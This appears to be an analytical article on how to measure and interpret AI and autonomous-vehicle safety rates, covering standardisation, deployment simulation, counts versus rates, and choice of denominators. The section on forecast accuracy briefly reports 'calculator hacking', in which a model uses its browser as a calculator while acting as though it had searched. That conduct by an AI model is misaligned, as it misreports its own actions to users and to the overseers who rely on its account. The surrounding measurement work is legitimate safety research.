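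The gap is much larger in the Berkeley admissions data, where women's overall admission rate was 14.2 percentage points below men's. Zhou and colleagues attribute −28.7 points to the numbers admitted and +14.5 to the numbers of applicants. They conclude that women and men applied to different departments, but the two totals alone don't show that. Kitagawa's formula separates the two effects directly, giving −17.8 points for where people applied and +3.6 for admission rates within departments. The count-based method is more useful for finding which part of a system moved a metric, or for metrics that aren't averages, such as the number of distinct users.

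### Giving a new model old conversations

All of these methods require choosing strata. A developer can avoid that choice by giving a new model the same conversations that an old one received. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They drew user messages uniformly at random from real ChatGPT conversations, kept each conversation up to and including the chosen message (the "prefix"), and had the new model write the next reply.

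An automated grader checked each of these replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from sexual content to lying about tool use. After the new model's release, the same grader checked its replies in real traffic. The study covers about 1.3 million conversations with the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 between August 2025 and March 2026. The team sampled by turn, so long conversations supply more of the prefixes, and the results are rates per reply.

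The main study left out ChatGPT Enterprise, API and Codex traffic, as well as temporary chats, employees' conversations and any conversation with an attached file. It also left out users who hadn't allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. The rates therefore describe a filtered part of consumer traffic and exclude much of the business and coding use.

This is direct standardisation by experiment. The old conversations are the reference mix, and the new model's behaviour in them is something the researchers observe instead of calculating it from stratum rates. By changing one thing at a time, they can also separate the influences that Kitagawa's formula separates on paper:

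| Comparison | What stays fixed | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 both reply to GPT-5.2's prefixes | Conversations and test environment | Behaviour |
| GPT-5.4 replies to GPT-5.2's prefixes and to its own | Model and test environment | Traffic |
| GPT-5.4 replies to its own prefixes in the test environment and in production | Model and source of conversations | Realism of the test environment |

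Both rates in a comparison have to come from the same environment. The simulation gave harassment rates of 37.6 per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.2 and 36.5 for GPT-5.4, a fall of 3%. The real rates were 56.0 and 63.4, a rise of 13%. Anyone who compared GPT-5.2's real rate with GPT-5.4's simulated rate would have expected a fall of 35%.

### How good the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues compared their simulation's forecasts with those from Challenging Prompts, a set of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The set covers nine kinds of disallowed content, which gives 27 comparisons over three releases. The real rate changed at least 1.5-fold in 13 of them. The simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of the 13 (92%), and Challenging Prompts did so in 7 (54%).

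The margin is less impressive than it looks. Three of the six errors by Challenging Prompts concern extremism, where no model failed any test prompt, so the test predicted no change, which the researchers scored as wrong. A developer also cannot know before a release which rates will change 1.5-fold, and over all 27 comparisons the simulation was right in 20 (74%) and Challenging Prompts in 16 (59%).

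Predicting the rates themselves was harder. For GPT-5.4, the simulation did no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay where it had been with GPT-5.2. Its forecast was better in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66 for the hypothesis that it would be better). The simulation was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold, but in only 3 of the other 9. Assuming no change works well when rates are stable, but it cannot predict when they will shift.

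Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between predicted and real rates, on a logarithmic scale. This is weak evidence that they can predict change, because the real rates for GPT-5.4 range from 2 to 322 per 100,000. A forecaster who knew only which kinds of misbehaviour were common would also get a high correlation.

The simulation's largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. GPT-5.2's rate had been 11.0, so the simulation predicted a steep fall when the rate in fact tripled.

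OpenAI's summary of the study describes the GPT-5.4 predictions as pre-registered, but the paper reports two rounds of registration. The team registered its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. After the release, it improved the simulator and registered new forecasts in April, before looking at the results. It later found two errors in the figures for the competing methods, and correcting them made the simulator compare less favourably. Its final advantage over Challenging Prompts in predicting rates (p = 0.047) is therefore suggestive at best.

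### Errors from the environment and from the traffic

The error in a forecast is the product of two ratios, one for the traffic and one for the environment:

forecast ÷ real rate = (GPT-5.4 on old prefixes ÷ GPT-5.4 on new prefixes) × (GPT-5.4 on new prefixes ÷ real rate)

If the old conversations double the estimate and the environment halves it, the forecast is right by luck. Williams and colleagues found that the two errors did sometimes partly cancel, and that the environment accounted for most of the largest forecast errors. With a perfectly realistic environment, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. They suspect that the environment's error came mainly from a difference between the software that produced the simulated replies and the software used in production. They say they have since fixed this.

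The remaining 2.5-fold error is also an estimate of how much traffic alone can change a safety rate. The same model, in the same environment, had a rate about 2.5 times as high in one set of conversations as in another, though both sets came from the same product a few months apart. This was the largest difference among 20 categories, some of them rare, so chance may have inflated it. The prefixes also contain replies by different models, so the two sets differ in more than what users asked.

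Realism is hardest to achieve for agents because their next step depends on files and services outside the conversation. In a separate experiment with about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, the team had another language model simulate the results of the agent's actions. When that model could consult a copy of the code, records of past actions and the original session, a grader picked out the real session no more often than chance. Without that help, the grader was right about 88% of the time.

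Researchers outside the company can use public conversations as their reference mix. When Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts with WildChat, a public set of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from 1.75-fold to 2.44-fold. The forecasts correctly identified which of two models would do better in 64% of cases. According to OpenAI's alignment blog, 95% of predictions from WildChat came within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. Forecasts with this much error can distinguish a common failure from a very rare one, but they are much too imprecise to show that a model's failure rate has halved.

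### Uses and users that old conversations can't represent

A simulation can find only failures that the sampled conversations provoke. In an example from Williams and colleagues, a catastrophic failure happens once in 10 million conversations, so a simulation of 1 million would have about a 10% chance of containing a case. They suggest oversampling risky conversations and giving each one less weight to correct for it. But this wouldn't help if a new model can do something that no earlier model could, because nobody would have asked for it in the old conversations. They caution that their results don't show how well the method would work after a sudden change in what models can do.

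The simulation also doesn't account for how users adapt to a model, because it replaces only one reply and keeps the earlier messages, which users wrote in response to the old model. Suppose that 1,000 conversations with distressed users reach a twentieth message under the old model, and that the new model would fail in 5% of its replies at that point. The simulation would count 50 failures. If the new model would have calmed half of those users earlier, only 500 conversations would get that far, with perhaps 25 failures. If the new model instead drew users into longer, worsening conversations, the simulation would make it look too safe.

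Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement. Simulating users may add errors, and the models they compared were closely related. Their graders also looked only at the last reply, so harm that builds up over a conversation would have been hard to detect in either version.

### Changes within one deployment

Safety rates can also change a lot between releases. Williams and colleagues tracked weekly rates for GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and compared the variation within each model's deployment with the change from one model to the next. For the median category, the variation within a deployment was larger. For the categories that moved most, those above the 75th percentile, the change between models was larger.

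The researchers warn against concluding that traffic matters more than the model, because OpenAI also updated the system prompt (the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation) and made other adjustments during the deployments. The model's behaviour may therefore have changed even though it kept the same name.

Chance probably contributed too. The GPT-5.1 sample has about 200,000 conversations over four weeks, or 50,000 a week. At the observed rate of 5.5 per 100,000, a typical week would have about three unsafe replies about self-harm. Chance alone could easily produce one case in one week and five in the next.

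Even so, the finding is a reason to doubt simple comparisons between the month before a release and the month after. A developer could check such a comparison by splitting an earlier deployment in half and comparing the halves. If the rate often changes as much within a deployment as it did at the release, the change at the release isn't good evidence about the new model. The researchers also suggest that a simulation should use the most recent conversations available, although they used a longer period themselves.

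### The rising trend in Claude's user feedback

The study of Claude conversations by Sharma and colleagues reports a trend over time that is much harder to interpret than its results for a single week. Anthropic doesn't keep ordinary conversations for long, so the researchers used conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down, which it keeps longer. They analysed about 43,000 of these for each month from October 2024 to October 2025, and fewer for November. The share with moderate or severe potential to disempower the user rose over the period, with a sharp increase around June 2025.

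Part of the rise came from a change in the mix of subjects. Software's share of the rated conversations fell, while the six subjects with the highest rates all became more common. But the rates within those six subjects also rose, so the change in mix can't explain the whole trend. Sharma and colleagues don't report how much each contributed. Kitagawa's formula couldn't separate the two effects without further work, because it requires every conversation to belong to exactly one stratum, and these subjects can overlap.

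Splitting by subject also doesn't control for who gives feedback. Suppose that 2% of conversations in every subject have this potential throughout the year, and that users at first rate all conversations equally often. If users become twice as likely to rate those conversations as the others, their share of the feedback data rises to 4 ÷ (4 + 98), or 3.9%. The measured rate would nearly double in every subject, with no change in Claude or in what people use it for.

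Sharma and colleagues suggest one way this could happen. As models improve, fewer people complain about basic failures, so other conversations make up a larger share of the feedback. The ratings are consistent with this, since the share of thumbs up rose from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.7% a year later. But if the rate stayed constant among conversations with a thumbs up and among those with a thumbs down, this shift could raise the overall rate by at most 11% (83.7 ÷ 75.7 = 1.106). A larger rise would require some other change in who gives feedback, how they use Claude, or Claude itself.

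Signs that the user was vulnerable increased more than any other related risk factor. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or more vulnerable users may have started giving feedback. The researchers think it less likely that people's lives became so much harder within a year. The sharp increase came shortly after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, but the trend built up over several months, and a change in the model alone should have caused a sudden jump. The researchers don't attribute the trend to any one cause.

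### When the graders change

A change in the people or programs that grade conversations can also look like a change in behaviour. Zhang and Esposito (2026) studied an AI agent that conducts job interviews in a preliminary working paper, *Reliability of AI Agents*. Human reviewers scored 2,611 of its interviews between March and August 2026. One reviewer scored alone until late May, when a stricter one joined and took over about half the work. The agent's average scores then stopped improving.

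The arithmetic is the same as for a traffic mix, with reviewers in place of strata:

change in average score = change in the agent + sum over reviewers of (change in share of scoring × reviewer's leniency)

The two reviewers' scores for interviews from the same batches differed by 0.79 standard deviations. Giving the stricter reviewer half of the interviews would therefore lower the average score by about 0.4 standard deviations, even if the agent stayed the same. After adjusting for this difference, Zhang and Esposito found that the agent had improved by 0.53 standard deviations.

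They could make this adjustment only because both reviewers scored interviews from the same period. The adjustment also assumes that neither reviewer became stricter over time and that neither got the harder interviews. If the company had replaced one reviewer with the other overnight, it couldn't have told from the scores alone whether the agent or the grading had changed. It would have had to ask the new reviewer to score some of the old recordings.

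## When a count answers the question and when a rate does

A safety rate that an analyst has corrected for traffic mix, grading and chance still doesn't show how much harm a service causes in total. Someone deciding whether to ask a chatbot about a health worry wants to know how often such conversations go wrong, which is a rate. A health ministry deciding how many crisis counsellors to hire wants to know how many people need one, which is a count. Exposure connects the two:

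total harm = exposure × harm per unit of exposure

If exposure grows while harm per unit of exposure falls, total harm can go either way.

### The break-even rule

Suppose exposure grows *g*-fold and harm per unit of exposure changes to *k* times its former value. Total harm changes to *g* × *k* times its former value, so it falls only if

k < 1/g

If use doubles, harm per use has to fall by more than half before total harm falls. In the earlier dilution example, growth in coding doubled the invented service's traffic, and the aggregate rate dropped from 40.2 to 20.6 per 100,000. The new rate was 51.2% of the old one, just above the 50% at which total harm would have stayed the same, so the number of harmful conversations rose slightly.

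ChatGPT has grown so fast that the rate of a harm must fall steeply before the number of people affected falls. IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026) collects the weekly user totals that OpenAI has announced, which rose from 100 million in November 2023 to about 700 million in July 2025, 800 million in October 2025 and 1.2 billion in autumn 2026. For a harm to affect fewer people in autumn 2026 than in November 2023, the share of weekly users it affects would have to be less than a twelfth of what it was.

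Over shorter periods, a large cut in the rate can more than offset growth in users. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that new safeguards and an updated model had cut the rate of replies that fell short of its policies on self-harm and suicide by 65% since August. If conversations about these subjects grew in step with the number of users, the number of such replies would still be about 40% below its August level at 1.2 billion users, 1.71 times the August number (1.71 × 0.35 = 0.6). It would return to its August level at about 2 billion users. With users growing by 50% a year, a 65% cut offsets about 2.6 years of growth.

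The growth factor has to measure the same thing as the denominator of the rate. Suppose the number of users grows by 50% and each user sends 50% more messages. Messages then grow 2.25-fold, so total harm falls only if harm per message drops below 44% of its old value. An analyst who used growth in users instead would set the threshold at 67% and might report a fall in total harm that hadn't happened.

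### Converting a percentage into people

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, but it did not say how many weekly users it had. Journalists multiplied the rate by the 800 million users that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had announced earlier that month. ABC7 Bay Area's *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* (2025) gave the result as 1.2 million people a week.

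The percentage and the count led to very different descriptions, both accurate. OpenAI called conversations of this kind "extremely rare", while Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* called the numbers of people "disturbingly large in absolute terms".

By late September 2026, OpenAI was citing 1.2 billion weekly users, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*. If the share had stayed at 0.15%, the number of people would have risen to 1.8 million a week. The number would have stayed at 1.2 million only if the share had fallen to 0.10%. The 1.8 million figure is projected from the 2025 share, and the main uncertainty is whether that share has changed. Rounding alone gives a range of 1.74 to 1.86 million. OpenAI also warned that small differences in how it measures such rare conversations can significantly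 change the result.

Even if the share is right, the result covers only one week. Adding up 52 weeks at the 2025 level would give 62 million, but it would count a person 52 times if they wrote about suicide every week.

Multiplying by a second percentage can produce a number with no basis. ABC7 Bay Area also reported that, by OpenAI's own admission, ChatGPT fails to direct people to resources such as crisis helplines 9% of the time. The 9% comes from a deliberately difficult test on self-harm and suicide, in which OpenAI graded replies on several conditions and the new model complied with the company's policies 91% of the time. It therefore doesn't measure how often ChatGPT fails in ordinary use or how often it leaves out a referral. A reader who applied it to the 1.2 million would conclude that ChatGPT fails 108,000 people a week.

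A company that publishes only a percentage, or only a relative improvement, leaves others to work out the count. Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* quotes a warning from Steven Adler, who used to lead safety research projects at OpenAI, that AI companies are more inclined to publish material that reflects well on them. A developer could address part of this concern by publishing both the share and the number of users for the same week.

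### The case for and against counts

People who provide services need counts, because they can't work out how many staff to hire from a rate like 0.15% alone. Mengesha and colleagues use an estimate that 18% of ChatGPT's users are in the United States. If those users show signs of suicidal planning at the same rate as everyone else, about 216,000 of the 1.2 million are in the US. Johannes Heidecke, who leads safety systems at OpenAI, told Platformer that the company was exploring a button that would connect users to a hotline or an emergency contact. If 5% of those 216,000 people pressed it, hotlines would have to answer nearly 11,000 extra contacts a week.

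Counts also show the scale of a problem. A rate of 0.15% could mean 12 people out of 8,000 or 1.2 million out of 800 million, but only the second would justify building a national referral service.

The main objection to counts is that they grow with popularity. If a chatbot loses half its users to a less safe competitor, its count of harmful conversations will probably halve, and the competitor's count will rise by more than the first chatbot's fell. Anyone judging the two products by their counts would wrongly conclude that the first had become safer.

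Counts of reported incidents also grow when reporting increases. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection based mostly on news articles, for cases in which chatbots encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. They found two entries for 2024, each about one person's suicide. For 2025 they found 12 entries, which together represented between 10,014 and 110,025 instances of harm. Nearly all of the increase in instances came from two entries, one of them about OpenAI's statement on how many users show suicidal signs. If OpenAI had published nothing, the recorded increase would have been much smaller.

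The same search in the OECD's database found 8 matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. Many were duplicates or articles about chatbots in general. The database groups news articles within a four-day window, so a later report on the same death can be counted as a new incident. After the researchers removed the duplicates and general articles, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. Four people were harmed in the three 2025 cases.

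A third difficulty is that much of the distress in chatbot conversations would exist without the chatbot. Platformer cites an estimate that 12.6% of Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024. Any service that many young adults use will have users in crisis, even if it never makes anyone worse. To estimate the chatbot's effect, an analyst would have to compare what happened to these people with what would have happened without the chatbot. Suppose ChatGPT helped 2% of the 1.2 million and made matters worse for 1%. Then 12,000 more people would be better off than worse off. The published count would still be 1.2 million if those percentages were reversed.

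### Four combinations of exposure and harm

Since neither number is enough on its own, Mengesha and colleagues estimate both. To answer a monitoring question in their fixed form, they estimate total harm and exposure in two successive periods and calculate whether harm per unit of exposure rose or fell.

The quality of the evidence limits how confident the answer can be. Direct measurements from an authoritative source rank highest, followed by estimates pieced together from partial sources, and then by the judgment of experts. If the experts can't agree, or if their plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, the analyst gives no estimate. Otherwise, the two trends place the question in one of four categories:

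| Category | Exposure | Harm per exposure | Total harm | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escalating | Rising or flat | Rising | Rises | Urgent investigation, possibly regulation |
| Mitigating | Rising | Falling or flat | Rises or falls | Continued monitoring |
| Concentrating | Falling | Rising or flat | Rises or falls | Protection for those still exposed |
| Receding | Falling or flat | Falling | Falls | Continuing the current strategy |

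The column for total harm is an addition to the original scheme, calculated by multiplying the two trends. The "Mitigating" label can apply whether total harm is rising or falling. If exposure triples and harm per exposure halves, total harm rises by half. If harm per exposure instead drops to a quarter, total harm falls by a quarter. The break-even rule separates these two cases. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that a "Mitigating" label can go with large and growing harm, and advise reading it alongside the estimates.

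### An estimate for conversations about self-harm

Their main case is the earlier question about how chatbots respond to US users who seek support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. No source counts the harmful conversations, so they built the estimate in steps:

1. They took published totals of ChatGPT's weekly users, kept the 18% in the US, and scaled up for other chatbots using ChatGPT's share of web traffic. This gave about 34 million weekly US users in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025.
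2. They assumed that 0.15% of these users had a relevant conversation each week, following OpenAI's figure. Over each year, this came to about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
3. They assumed that chatbots responded badly in 60% of these conversations until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October, based on OpenAI's evaluations of its successive default models.

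Harmful conversations rose by about two thirds, from about 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025. Exposure tripled, while harm per exposure fell from 60% to 33%. Harm per exposure would have had to fall to 20% for the total to stay the same.

The researchers class the case as "Mitigating" with a weight of 58.6%, compared with 9.8% for "Escalating" and 31.6% for unclassifiable. The weights come from a simulation that repeatedly redraws all four estimates, allowing for errors of up to about a factor of 2 in harm and 1.5 in exposure. The researchers chose these error factors by judgment, so the weights depend on that choice and don't measure how often the method is right.

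The simulation also draws harm and exposure independently, although the harm estimate is the exposure estimate multiplied by a failure rate. If the researchers overestimated the number of users by 30%, both estimates would be 30% too high and harm per exposure wouldn't change. Treating the errors as unrelated therefore overstates this source of uncertainty in the ratio.

The more serious weakness is that neither trend is based on measurements of how users or chatbots changed in real traffic. The 0.15% is an estimate for October 2025, which the researchers applied to every month of both years. The threefold growth in exposure is therefore only growth in the number of users. If the true share in 2024 was 0.25%, there were about 4 million harmful conversations that year as well, and total harm didn't rise. If it was 0.10%, total harm grew 2.5-fold.

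The share multiplies both harm and exposure, so it cancels out of harm per exposure as long as it is constant within each year. The fall to 0.55 therefore depends almost entirely on the failure rates in the third step, which come from the same kind of difficult test and don't represent ordinary use. If chatbots failed in real conversations only a tenth as often as in the tests, the totals would be 240,000 and 400,000 instead of 2.4 million and 4 million. The trend would be the same if that ratio stayed constant.

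Some evidence suggests that the tests also overstate the trend. The assumed drop from 60% to 8% between GPT-4o, the older default model, and the October version of GPT-5 is a fall of 87%. Clinicians who compared the same two models' replies to difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide found only 52% fewer undesired answers from the newer one. If 52% is the right figure and the August version was no better than GPT-4o, harm per exposure would have fallen only to about 0.8 of its 2024 level. Total harm would have grown about 2.4-fold, and the label would still be "Mitigating".

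The monthly figures suggest that by the end of 2025 the problem had shrunk back to its January 2024 level, though a reader of the annual totals would think it was still growing. Under the same assumptions, harmful conversations reached well over half a million a month in July 2025, just before the failure rate dropped. In December there were about 126,000, slightly fewer than the 133,000 in January 2024. Between January 2024 and December 2025, the number of users grew 7.1-fold while the failure rate fell by a factor of 7.5, just enough to offset the growth in users. Mengesha and colleagues note that their classifier can't detect a rise and fall within a period.

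### Limits on catastrophic events per year

For very severe harms, a developer or regulator may want to limit the expected number of events per year, whatever the amount of use. If a service handles N conversations a year and the limit is L expected events, the average probability of a catastrophe per conversation must satisfy

p ≤ L/N

Suppose the limit is 0.01 events a year, or one a century. For a service with 10 billion conversations a year, the probability of an event can be at most one in a trillion per conversation. If the service grows to 30 billion, the maximum falls to one in three trillion, so a model that met the limit last year may now exceed it even if its behaviour hasn't changed.

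A limit per use, by contrast, allows more incidents as use grows. In Koopman and Kane's example of one incident per 100 million kilometres, a fleet that triples its annual distance is allowed three times as many incidents. If the chatbot operator kept its limit at one in a trillion per conversation while traffic tripled, the expected number of catastrophes would rise to 0.03 a year, or one every 33 years.

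A clean record is very weak evidence that a service meets such a limit. When no event has occurred in *n* independent conversations, the 95% upper confidence bound on the probability per conversation is about 3/n. Ten billion conversations without a catastrophe rule out only probabilities above about 3 in 10 billion, which is 300 times the permitted level. The operator would need 300 years of traffic at the same volume to show from its record alone that it meets the limit. Higher traffic wouldn't shorten that time, because the permitted probability per conversation falls in proportion. The operator has to rely on other evidence, such as tests of what the model can do and controls on who can use it.

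When an annual limit applies to each company separately, the total risk allowed grows with the number of companies. If ten companies with 1 billion conversations each had a limit of 0.01 expected catastrophes a year, together they could cause 0.1, ten times as many as a single company with the same limit and all 10 billion conversations. A regulator who cares about the total would have to divide one limit among the companies, for instance in proportion to their use.

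Dividing by conversations makes sense only for catastrophes that conversations cause. The chance that someone steals a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) depends mainly on the company's security and on who wants them. Ten times as many homework questions wouldn't make theft ten times as likely. The probability per year is the natural measure for such a risk, because a probability per conversation would fall as traffic grew even though the danger stayed the same.

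### What the law asks developers to report

Most legal reporting duties for AI concern individual incidents. The EU AI Act requires serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems to be reported to national authorities. Providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks report to the EU AI Office. According to Mengesha and colleagues, these reports lead to individual investigations, and nobody has a mandate to combine or publish them. They also criticise the Act's definition of a serious incident for leaving out many harms that most people would consider serious.

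Two American state laws, California's SB 53 (the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act) and New York's RAISE Act, which applies from 2027, are narrower. They cover only a handful of developers of the most advanced models, and only incidents involving catastrophic harm, security breaches or loss of control over a model.

None of these incident-reporting duties requires a rate. That is reasonable for catastrophes, since a single loss of control deserves an investigation however many conversations the model has handled, but less so for common harms. Mengesha and colleagues argue that individual reports can't measure harms that are widespread or too private for people to report, and that these need surveys and data from the companies. The EU AI Act and its code of practice for general-purpose models require providers to collect and analyse data after release, but neither specifies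 a method of analysis, so a provider could track counts, rates or both.

California's SB 243, a law on companion chatbots enacted in 2025, requires operators to report annually, from July 2027, how many times they referred users to crisis services. This count will be hard to interpret, because it will rise if more users are in crisis, if the service grows, or if the operator gets better at recognising a crisis.

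One person can also add to such a total many times. According to PolitiFact, OpenAI said in a court filing that ChatGPT had directed Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. A count of the alerts that ChatGPT sends to parents would also be incomplete. Common Sense Media's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* asks how many families have linked their accounts and how often the system fails to send a needed alert. Without those two numbers, a low count could mean that few teenagers are in danger or that few parents have linked their accounts.

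US regulators have required companies to report certain self-driving car crashes since 2021, but analysts have to find the denominator, miles driven, elsewhere. Mengesha and colleagues count 537 relevant reports for 2024 and 1,021 for 2025, although some crashes may appear more than once. They had to combine mileage figures from an industry association with milestones that Waymo, the largest operator, had announced on social media. They estimate 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025, so the estimated rate fell from 9.4 to 5.4 incidents per million miles.

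The step from Waymo's miles to the whole industry's is partly circular. The researchers averaged two estimates of Waymo's share, 49% of miles and 68% of crash reports. The share of crash reports is a good estimate of the share of miles only if Waymo's cars crash as often per mile as everyone else's. The conclusion still holds, because using either share alone would give between about 4.4 and 7.5 incidents per million miles in 2025, below 9.4.

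The number of incidents nearly doubled because the rate fell only to 58% of its former value, and it would have had to fall to about 30% to keep the count level. But autonomous miles may replace miles that people would have driven, and Mengesha and colleagues say that a full analysis should subtract the harm avoided. If human drivers would have had 8 comparable incidents per million miles, autonomous cars had 81 more incidents than human drivers would have had over the same miles in 2024, and 475 fewer in 2025. If the technology is safer than what it replaces, growth in its use reduces total harm, even as the legally required count rises.

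## Choosing a denominator for a stated safety claim

A company that runs driverless taxis can divide its crashes by miles, trips, cars or passengers, and each rate measures something different. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) argues that evaluators too often start from whatever data a deployed AI system produces. It recommends starting from the claim or decision, and only then working out what to measure. For safety rates, the claim therefore determines the denominator. If a claim is about people in crisis, the denominator should count conversations with people in crisis, even if counting all conversations is much easier.

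"This chatbot rarely harms its users" is too vague to settle the matter. It could mean that few replies are harmful, that few people receive a harmful reply in a week, or that people in crisis usually get a good answer. More specific claims each point to a denominator:

| Claim | Fitting denominator | What would distort the rate |
|---|---|---|
| A reply picked at random is unlikely to be harmful | Messages (replies only) | Growth in harmless chat or automated requests |
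| A conversation is unlikely to include a harmful reply | Conversations | Longer conversations |
| Few people encounter harm in a given week | Users active that week | Shared or duplicate accounts, a different time window |
| The model responds well to people in crisis | Conversations with signs of a crisis | A wider or narrower filter, false positives |
| An agent can carry out a task without causing harm | Agent runs, by kind of task | Longer tasks, runs that the agent abandons |
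| An agent's individual steps seldom break the rules | Actions | Waiting, or software that splits one step into several |
| An agent can safely work unsupervised for an hour | Hours of agent work | Faster hardware, idle time |

### Flights, hours and passenger-miles

Airlines have the same choice of denominators. Barnett (2007), in *Measure for Measure*, found nine measures of aviation safety in recent use. They included accidents per million departures, fatal accidents per 100,000 flight hours and passenger deaths per 100 million passenger-miles (a passenger-mile is one passenger carried one mile).

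Dividing by hours or miles makes sense if a flight twice as long is twice as dangerous. Barnett, a statistician at MIT, checked this against the 15 scheduled US domestic jet flights that ended in fatal accidents between 1987 and 2006. One emergency began at cruising altitude, and the other 14 began during take-off, climb, descent or landing, which every flight goes through once. The 15 flights were also slightly shorter than average, at 626 miles compared with about 750.

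A passenger's risk of death depends mainly on the number of flights. Barnett estimates that flying from Montreal to Vancouver with stops in Toronto and Calgary is about three times as risky as flying non-stop, although the distance is almost the same. Multiplying an average death rate per mile by the distance would give almost the same risk for both trips.

The choice of denominator can also change which kind of flying looks most dangerous. Darby (2012), in *Absolute Zero*, reports US accident rates for 2011 by departure and by flight hour. Dividing one rate by the other gives the average length of a flight:

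| Type of service | Accidents | Per 100,000 departures | Per 100,000 flight hours | Hours per flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large scheduled airlines | 28 | 0.314 | 0.162 | 1.9 |
| Commuter airlines | 4 | 0.714 | 1.303 | 0.5 |
| Cargo and charter | 3 | 1.987 | about 0.6 | about 3.2 |

The hourly rate for cargo and charter flights is calculated from Darby's statement that air taxis, at 1.500, had 2.4 times that rate. Cargo and charter flights had nearly three times as many accidents per departure as commuter flights, but about half as many per hour, because each flight lasted about six times as long. Neither ranking is reliable with only three and four accidents, but the difference in flight length causes the reversal and would do so with larger numbers too.

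A passenger deciding whether to board needs the rate per departure, while an engineer studying parts that wear out in flight may need the rate per hour.

Barnett has similar doubts about numerators. Between the early 1970s and the mid-1980s, accidents on US domestic jets more than doubled, while those that killed more than half the passengers fell by a factor of eight. From 1987 to 2006, the yearly accident rate per departure had a correlation of −0.18 with passengers' risk of death per flight, which is indistinguishable from no relationship with 20 years of data. A rate with the right denominator can still be a poor measure of safety if most of the events in its numerator are minor.

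Some claims hold whichever denominator is used. A study for the FAA, the US aviation regulator, and its Canadian counterpart examined 1,036 accidents involving large passenger aircraft between 1968 and 2007. The accident rate fell markedly per flight, per passenger and per passenger-mile. If an AI developer's harm rate fell per message, per conversation and per user, the developer would have similarly strong evidence of a decline, although an increase in low-risk users could still lower all three rates.

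### Miles, places and types of road

Distance is usually a good denominator for road crashes, because a car that drives twice as far has about twice as many chances to crash. Waymo reports that its driverless taxis had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles up to June 2026. It estimates that human drivers would have had 3.77 per million miles in the same places, so its rate is 82% lower.

Much of the work behind this comparison is deciding which human miles to count. The human benchmark is 1.95 in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco. Waymo's overall rate is 66% below the Phoenix benchmark and 90% below the San Francisco one, so the choice of city could greatly change the result. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues matched human drivers to Waymo by vehicle type, road type and location.

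Waymo's current figures use the same approach. They compare its taxis only with human-driven passenger vehicles on the types of road that Waymo used, excluding freeways, and give more weight to the parts of each city where its taxis drive most. This is standardisation with Waymo's own driving as the reference mix. Crashes are more common late at night, but Waymo can't adjust for the time of day because its data on human mileage are annual averages.

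The human benchmark has to change when the traffic mix changes. Phoenix accounted for 40% of the driverless miles Waymo had driven through December 2025, but only 23% of the miles it added in the next six months. At each city's June benchmark, human drivers would have had 3.64 injury crashes per million miles on the older miles and 3.99 on the newer ones. A fixed benchmark would have made Waymo look slightly worse for expanding into places where human drivers have more injury crashes per mile.

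Both sides of a comparison also need the same unit of analysis. Waymo gives the example of two cars that each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. Nationally, there were 1.9 police-reported crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles in 2022. A taxi company counts each of its own cars that crashes, so its rate should be compared with 3.3. If an analyst used 1.9 instead, a company whose cars crashed as often as everyone else's would appear more than 70% worse.

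An independent study supports Waymo's main conclusion. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, 2026) counted only crashes that a person would probably have reported to the police, and found 64 in about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, or 1.3 per million. For human drivers, Collision Repair Mag gives 900,509 crashes in about 222 billion miles, or 4.1 per million. Waymo's rate was therefore 68% lower.

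In San Francisco, IIHS found that Waymo's crash rate was 35% lower than that of human drivers, while Waymo reports a rate 90% lower. The two figures support different claims, because IIHS included crashes without injuries and stopped at the end of 2024, while Waymo's figure covers injury crashes and runs to June 2026. *Rise of the machines*, the independent paper behind the IIHS announcement, still had to get its denominator, Waymo's mileage, from the company.

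### At-risk denominators

A crash can't injure passengers in an empty taxi, so including empty taxis makes driverless crashes look less severe. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found that someone was hurt in 28% of a sample of driverless crashes, compared with 66% of crashes involving human drivers. Among occupied taxis, the driverless figure was 44%, so empty taxis explained about 42% of the apparent difference in severity. Jang warns that counting only occupied taxis creates another problem, because trips with passengers may differ from empty ones in route, time and speed.

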